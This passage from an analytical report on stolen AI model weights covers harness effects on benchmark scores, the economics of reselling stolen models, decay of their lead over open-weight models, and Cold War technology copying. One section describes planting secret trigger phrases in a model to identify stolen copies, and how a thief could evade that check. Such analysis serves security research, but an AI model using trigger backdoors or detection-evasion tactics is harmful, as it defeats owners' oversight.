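| Updates | Maintain the software, and steal or train a newer model |

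Of these parts, the harness has the most direct effect on what the model can do.

### Two harnesses for the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players must work out the rules and the goal themselves, and the score depends partly on how few actions they take. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes two ways of testing a model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. The table combines results from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

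| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

More reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness for about $26,000. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% for about $23,000.

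OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with these two features, so the standard harness put them in an unfamiliar situation.

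The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and still scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem easier than the hidden ones. Most of the improvement from 38.3% to 99.9% must come from GPT-6 Astra's weights.

The gaps in the table would matter little to a thief, because the standard harness is deliberately bare. ARC Prize needed OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning, but a thief who runs the model can keep that reasoning in the conversation and have the model summarize the text when it gets too long.

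A thief could run stolen weights with free software, which may work as well as the developer's own. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of an open-source harness with Claude Opus 5, whose official score on that benchmark was 30.16%. The harness saved every move in a log file and let the model search the log and write its own programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 programs across 25 games and scored 99.95%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, apparently on the public games, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

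### Coding agents and free harnesses

Programming tests are a better guide to ordinary work, and the choice of harness matters much less on them. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The last is a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

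Scores that high leave little room for a better harness to help. But results were also similar on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across all seven models, switching harnesses changed the result on about 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Much of the apparent harness effect in single runs may therefore be chance.

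*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports similar results for open-weight models on 642 harder tasks. Across three free harnesses, Kimi K3 solved between 96.0% and 97.7% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 between 95.6% and 96.6%, while a third model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points. Kimi K3's best score was within two points of the 99.4% achieved by a leading commercial product, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

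Earlier studies found larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that developers' own scores were about 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results for Claude and Gemini models of that generation. Newer models may depend less on the software around them, though the studies used different tests and many relied on single runs.

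Some combinations of model and harness still work badly. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models fine-tuned for one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A thief who tried only one harness could therefore misjudge what a stolen model can do.

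The thief may not need to steal the developer's harness. Liu and Han connected Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, to Qwen models on their own machines and blocked all other network access while the agents worked. A thief with Claude's weights could probably connect them to Claude Code in the same way. Missing later updates might not matter much either. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

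Harnesses differ more in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. For Kimi K3, Dan and colleagues measured 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. A thief with few chips could therefore get about twice as much work from them by choosing the more efficient free harness.

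### Could a thief sell access?

Banerjee's case against selling access to a stolen model is that the owner has lower costs and can respond with a better model. The market for open-weight models is a useful comparison because hosting companies also sell access to models they did not pay to develop.

A small seller would lose money. At DeepSeek's ratio of tokens read to tokens written, Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 bring in about $20 per million tokens written, including what customers pay for tokens read. The 16-chip system described earlier costs about $120 per million tokens written, so its owner would have to charge six times Moonshot's prices to break even.

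A large seller could serve the model for much less. Adjusting DeepSeek's 52 cents per million tokens written for K3's size and a rent of $4 per chip-hour gives a rough estimate of $3, well below the price. Developers charge more than the cost of serving partly because they have to pay for research and training, which a thief doesn't. So Banerjee's argument about costs rules out a small seller but not a company with thousands of chips and good engineers.

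Such a company could, however, legally use the same chips to host an open-weight model. Anyone can download that model, so competition tends to push its price towards the cost of serving it. The thief could charge more for a stolen model because its only other seller would be the developer, but customers would pay extra only for its advantage over the best open-weight model. That advantage might soon have been worth very little for GPT-6 Astra, since Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it on one general index about two months after its launch.

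The owner's next model would also cut into the thief's sales. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its frontier model in November, less than three months after launching it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks, with fewer tokens and lower cost. Banerjee says a stolen unreleased model could sell well at first, but expects the owner to release its best model in response and win the customers back.

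A thief would do best with customers the owner won't serve. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for example, and criminals may pay extra for a model that never refuses. The owner's lower prices don't help these customers. Most large companies elsewhere would avoid buying access to a stolen model, because they could face lawsuits and lose the service without warning.

The thief could also sell the file and leave the buyer to run it. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million, though good open-weight models could make the file worth much less. The price would fall further because the buyer couldn't be sure the thief wouldn't sell the same file to someone else.

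### How an owner could recognise its model

Anyone who sells access to a stolen model also gives its developer a chance to test it. Banerjee suggests that the developer could train the model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a rival's service reacts the same way, the developer has good evidence that the service is running the stolen model.

Using several phrases would make the evidence stronger and harder to remove. Suppose the developer trains in 50 phrases, each with a random four-digit number as its answer. An unrelated model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each number correctly. If the thief's fine-tuning erases 47 of the answers, the service can still give the other three, and an unrelated model would have only about a 1 in 50 million chance of matching that many.

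A developer that planted no phrases could compare the two models' answers to unusual questions, or ask for passages its own model had memorised. Similar answers are weaker evidence than planted phrases, because a model distilled from the developer's API may also give similar answers. It would be unlikely to learn planted phrases, which almost never come up in ordinary use. If the rival's API gives enough information about token probabilities, the developer could also use the method that Carlini and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models to recover the rival model's last matrix and compare it with its own. A separately trained model would have a different matrix, even if it was distilled from the developer's API.

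A thief could make this difficult by selling only finished work, such as completed programs, so that outsiders could not send prompts to the model. The developer would also have to be careful about publishing its proof, because a thief who learned the phrases could block them.

### Thieves who need no customers

The risk of the model being recognized and competition from its developer do little to limit a state or criminal group that uses the model in private. An intelligence service that wants to search intercepted messages does not care whether the developer sells the same ability for less, and it never has to let the developer prompt the model. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because being caught would harm it diplomatically.

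Such a thief still needs a harness and tools for its own work, but the model can help build them. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run code, and the model wrote its own planners and search programs for each game, and sometimes small software libraries. Outside companies can also adapt quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the developers of the coding agent Devin, who were adding the model to their own harness on launch day. Unlike a thief, they had OpenAI's API and presumably its help.

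A small group of skilled users can use a stolen model with free software and a few scripts. A government that wants tens of thousands of officials to use it needs more of what a commercial developer provides, including a simple interface, controls on who can see which documents, and staff who fix faults. Its own technology department or a contractor could set these up around an open-weight model before any theft, then switch to the stolen one.

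## How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

A stolen model's absolute value, meaning what it can do, does not decline with age. A model that can translate a phone call or find a flaw in a web browser today will still be able to do so in ten years. Its relative value is how much better it is than anything the thief could download or buy instead, and that shrinks as other developers release better models. A government that builds its office systems around a stolen model will therefore eventually want to replace it.

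A company selling access to a stolen model depends almost entirely on how the model compares with others. A state using one in private depends more on what the model can do, although a rival with a better model may still outdo that state.

### How an index turns scores into months

A stolen model loses its advantage over free models when anyone can download one as good. The usual measure of how long that takes is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Measuring the lag is difficult because tests go out of date quickly, and two models have often not taken the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by putting models and tests on one scale. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the underlying formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

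score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can then be compared through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

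A gap in points can be converted into months by counting back from an open model's release to the date a closed model first passed its score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. Its rule was more generous to open models than the one used in the K2.6 example. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch refitted the index many times on random samples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch simply required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

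Frontier models led free ones by an average of eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress. A model stolen on its release day would therefore stay clearly better than free ones for about four months, and probably better for six or seven.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

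The choice of tests explains most of this difference. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the private questions of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. A developer can tune a model for public tests, or accidentally train it on their questions, but can hardly do either with questions the developer has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it knew the results. On its combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

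*How far behind are open models?* similarly concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also says that some tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, so such faults probably don't explain the eight-month gap.

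The lag also tends to be longer for harder tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises, but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months. AISI tested only a few networks, so the difference between short and long tasks is less certain than the overall shortening of the lag since 2025.

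Kimi K3 is a clearer example of how an average can mislead a thief. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the best closed models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. So in July, someone who needed reliable attacks of this kind could not have got them from K3, however small the gap in its average score.

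In September, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI's separate hacking index gives a similar result. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while Mythos Preview scored 165 and the best closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

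Forecasts based on one index can go wrong too. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all periods, since benchmarks are designed for the models of their time.

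On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

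The 64-day figure also understates how long a typical stolen model would have stayed ahead. Raschka starts from a new open model and looks back to the first closed model that was at least as good. Weaker closed models had lost their lead by the day the open model came out, but many had held it for longer than 64 days. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched on June 9 and scored lower than K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model matched it first, a thief who took it on launch day would have had an advantage for 148 days.

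Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure, the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The table lists the estimates from 2026.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
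| CAISI | May | General, including unpublished tests | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months |

These lags are short partly because developers of open-weight models can distil closed ones through their APIs. The lags also exclude models that developers use only internally, as Epoch AI and Raschka both point out, so open-weight models are further behind the frontier than these figures suggest. For a closed model already on sale, a reasonable middle estimate of the lag is six months, or perhaps eight for difficult or unusual work.

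### How long the advantage lasts

A thief can't use the model immediately. Outsiders needed about two months to serve DeepSeek's models nearly as efficiently as DeepSeek did, so two months is a plausible delay between the theft and full use. The thief's advantage over people with open-weight models then lasts for

advantage = lag + time from theft to release − delay

With a lag of six months, a model stolen on its release day gives the thief 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 months, and one stolen three months before release gives 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 months. The table's last column compares the thief with someone who can buy access to the model once it is on sale.

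| Time of the theft | Advantage over open-weight models | Advantage over paying customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 1 month |
| Release day | 4 months | None |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | None |

A thief who could otherwise buy access would still get some value from privacy and freedom from safeguards. But for a criminal, or a company in a country the developer doesn't serve, the middle column is mostly the relevant one.

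A delay in using a stolen model removes a more than proportional share of its value, because the lead is largest at the start. As a rough model, suppose the value of using it at any moment is proportional to the number of months until open-weight models catch up. The total value is then proportional to the square of the months left when the thief starts using it. With a six-month lead at release, a thief who starts on release day gets 6² = 36 units, while one who starts two months later gets 4² = 16, less than half as much. If the model is stolen three months before release, the same two-month delay leaves seven months and 7² = 49 units, about three times the value of a model stolen on release day and used after the same delay.

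The thief can't know the lag in advance. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. With a delay of two months, a Chinese laboratory that stole the best American model on its release day could have gained a lead of two months to a year over its domestic rivals.

### The same ability at a lower price

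A stolen model can also lose value because newer models do the same work more cheaply. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run many models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price per token, so the totals include the cost of lengthy reasoning. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. For science scores, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

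At those average rates, work that costs $1,000 on the day of the theft will cost someone else about $320 to $450 six months later, and $100 to $200 after a year. A thief gets part of this saving, since cheaper chips and better serving software also make an old model cheaper to run. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual reduction to technical progress other than hardware, such as better training data and more efficient architectures. Much of that progress is available only in new models. To benefit from it, the thief would have to distil the stolen model into a smaller one or switch to someone else's model.

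The cost of running the best model of the day on these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A thief who takes the newest model therefore gets one that is especially expensive to run, and its abilities will soon be available for much less.

The same trend brings frontier abilities to ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the top score among open-weight models that fit on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose 4.7-fold between May 2024 and May 2026.

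More recent scores suggest a similar or shorter lag. In August 2026, the investor Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. At half a byte per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March. So by this index, a home computer could do in August what had required a frontier model about five months before. However, the Qwen model used nearly four times as many tokens as the median model of its class, so it takes longer to answer.

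Stealing a large model is of very limited value to a criminal group without a data centre. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes at least eight of the largest chips. If the group can wait about a year, it can probably legally download a model with similar abilities that runs on one card.

### What the model can still do

Some uses don't depend on having the best model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that performance on many tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. If a stolen model already translates a spy agency's documents well enough, newer models won't make it less useful. But in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model on the other side can take away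 most of the stolen model's value.

Finding software flaws is a mixture of the two. A model that can find a flaw will always be able to find it, but the flaw is worthless to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix. Whether defenders find the flaw first depends on who has the better model.

Pilz and colleagues give a general reason to expect that defenders can have it. They describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

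p = f(i)

Cheaper chips and better methods raise f every year, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model. This helps the largest spenders too, so they reach each new ability first and have better models by the time others get it.

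A thief gets the leader's performance at the time of the theft without paying to develop the model, but doesn't get later improvements. Meanwhile, the leader can use its next model for defence, or let trusted defenders use the current one before anyone else.

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available. AISI also describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have shortened that time and could have attacked flaws while defenders were still looking for them. By autumn, the stolen weights would have been less useful against software whose owners had installed the fixes.

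It would still have been of some use, though. If a stolen model can find 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 900 of them, the attacker still has 100 and may need only one. Fixes also take time to reach users, and publishing them can help an attacker. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, worked out what each one repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but the published fixes showed where the flaws were. A stolen model could keep doing this for years with each new set of fixes, as long as it could understand them.

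In some fields, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts protein structures. Even a very good one might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. For a thief who wanted to design such an agent, the stolen model's usefulness would barely decline, and a lag of six or eight months would mainly affect when others could do the same.

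### What would slow the decay

A stolen model's weights don't change, so its lead over open-weight models lasts until the developers of those models catch up. Anything that slows those developers helps the thief by prolonging that lead.

Companies may stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, according to Epoch AI. Governments could also ban open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. Export controls could have a similar effect by reducing the chips available for training, which Moonshot expects to happen if it loses remote access to compute.

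A stolen model would also lose its value more slowly if leading laboratories kept their best models to themselves, since nobody else could buy or distil them. If a developer kept a model internal for a year, and others needed six months after its release to match it, a thief who took it at the start and needed two months to use it would have a 16-month advantage. If the developer had released the model immediately, the advantage would have been four months. Others might match an internal model sooner through their own research, though.

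How a pause in training would affect a stolen model's value depends on who pauses. If only the leading laboratories paused, open-weight developers would catch up with the stolen model about as quickly as before, or a little later if they had relied on distilling newer models. Until then, the thief would have a model as good as the best in the world. If everyone paused, that would remain true until training resumed. Defenders would have no newer model to help them find flaws, but they could run many more copies of the current one than the thief could. Pilz and colleagues expect large companies to have this advantage even when models stop improving.

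Faster progress at the frontier could also lengthen the thief's advantage, if others can't keep up. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on the ECI in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is nearly 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score from April, a rise about twice as fast as the earlier trend. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results arrive, so these figures may change. At 14 points a year, open-weight developers would take more than a year to close a 15-point gap. So far, though, they have been speeding up too. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

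## What does the history of copied military technology suggest?

The evidence from open-weight models covers only a few years. Older thefts of technology happened long enough ago for historians to say how long the copying took and whether the copier later produced something better. Four well-known cases come from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and its allies copied American weapons and computers.

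### Four Cold War copies

| Original | Copy | What the copier had | Original in use | Copy in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing B-29 bomber | Tupolev Tu-4 | Three complete aircraft | 1944 | 1949 |
| American plutonium bomb | RDS-1 | Design information from spies | 1945 | 1949 (first test) |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | K-13 | A captured missile, perhaps also drawings | 1956 | 1961 |
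| IBM System/360 computers | ES EVM | Manuals, software and some machines | 1965 | 1972 |

In the second half of 1944, three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. Engineers took one B-29 apart and made about 105,000 drawings, and some 900 factories and institutes worked on the project. The first copy, called the Tu-4, flew on May 19, 1947, less than two years after the order.

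The Soviet Union had the aircraft but not the industry that had built them. Soviet mills did not roll aluminium sheet in American thicknesses, for example, so engineers had to recalculate the strength of many parts. They also used Soviet engines and guns. Soviet factories built 847 Tu-4s, and Tupolev later enlarged the design into the Tu-85, which flew in 1951 and had nearly twice the range. The government cancelled the Tu-85 in favour of the much faster Tu-95, which Russia still flies.

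The Soviet Union had information about the American atomic bomb but no bomb to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in detail in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its version, RDS-1, on August 29, 1949. It spent much of the time in between finding uranium and building a reactor and a plant to produce plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists a design as only one of many requirements, along with processing plants, several kinds of specialist, computing power, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

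Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years on its first atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had their own lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but the leadership wanted to start with one that was known to work. In November 1955, the physicists tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb that was largely their own invention, three years after the first American one.

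In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, and one missile lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which had a copy, the K-13, in service by 1961. By some accounts a Swedish officer who spied for the Soviet Union also supplied drawings. The Sidewinder was unusually simple, with only about two dozen moving parts, yet a Soviet missile engineer later compared studying it to a university course. In the 1980s the design bureau behind the K-13 produced the R-73, which Western pilots who tested it after German reunification judged better than the Sidewinders of the day. China also copied the K-13, but its version entered service only in the 1970s. Political upheaval caused some of that delay, but the contrast with the Soviet Union also shows how much the speed of copying depends on the copier's industry.

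Copying computers turned out worst for the copiers. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, mainly to get the many programs written for it. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected, because the country had good designs of its own, such as the BESM-6. The Soviet bloc signed a treaty on the project in December 1968, and its engineers had to reproduce IBM's architecture with components their own factories could make. They delivered the first machines in 1972, after IBM had announced the successor, System/370, which later Soviet-bloc models also followed. The bloc built more than 15,000 of these computers. A few Soviet teams continued with original designs, but the main effort went into following IBM.

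### Knowledge that designs leave out

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that humanity could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons. Their academic work, published the same year, drew on interviews with dozens of people from American weapons laboratories. The designers' computer programs only approximated an explosion, so they also relied on judgement developed over years of designs and tests. If everyone with that experience retired, a later generation with all the documents would still have to reinvent part of the work.

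The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). Few records of the process had survived, and almost all the staff who knew it had left.

The history of the atomic bomb also shows that missing know-how is more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding in January 1947 to build one. But the first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked.

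Gilli and Gilli argue that such delays have become much longer because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each new component can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

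They argue that imitation is cheaper than innovation only under two conditions. The copier must already have, or be able to build quickly, the laboratories, machines and skilled workers needed to use foreign designs, and the know-how must spread easily. Both conditions held in 1906, when Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp and the German chemical industry could apply their existing skills to armour and shells.

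Neither condition holds for a modern fighter. Gilli and Gilli note that more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could supply only a fraction of what they knew. Production equipment can be just as specific. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union solved that problem in the 1980s by illegally buying better machines from a Japanese company.

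### China's fighters as a test

Gilli and Gilli concluded that some twenty years after China began work on its J-20 stealth fighter, the plane was still inferior to the American F-22. China had advantages that should have made copying easy, including foreign investment, open trade and large-scale cyber espionage.

Engines were their clearest example. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), an interview, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers could not work out why. Gilli explained that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out production procedures, or contain instructions that make sense only to people who were there when the designers chose them. An impurity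 in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can destroy an engine.

Gilli told Gady that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will can catch up. Gilli replied that some production techniques take a very long time to master, however much a country wants them. That explains a delay, but it doesn't show that China will stay behind.

The engine problem was evidently not permanent, since by 2021 China was fitting J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. National Security Journal's *The J-20 "Mighty Dragon"* puts the number of J-20s in service at more than 300, whereas the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying. Outsiders can't tell how good these aircraft and engines are.

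A country may also not need to match the best American fighter. A somewhat worse aircraft can be enough if the country has more of them close to home, along with good missiles. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced technologies are hard to copy. It quotes the Pentagon's 2021 judgement that China was at or near the frontier in many technologies. Gilli and Gilli's evidence therefore supports the claim that copying complex weapons has become slow, but not that it is no longer worthwhile. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, a gap of 12 years, compared with Germany's three to five.

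### What East Germany gained from its spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures what East Germany gained from stealing technology across its whole economy, which examples of individual weapons can't show. It uses a database from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 discussion paper describes how they used the Stasi's keywords to assign this information to 16 industrial sectors.

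For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and machinery don't explain. They then estimated an equation that is roughly

change in gap = β × espionage + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and the change is over three years. Espionage is the number of items the Stasi received in the preceding three years, relative to the sector's output. The other factors include patent applications, the gap at the start, and lasting differences between sectors. The estimate of β was −0.049, so more stolen information was associated with a shrinking gap. An increase in espionage of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) reduced the productivity ratio by about 7%.

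The Stasi might have spied most on sectors where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably hadn't planned, such as those after a productive informant stopped reporting, and estimated a larger effect. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the stolen information, and found no similar catching up.

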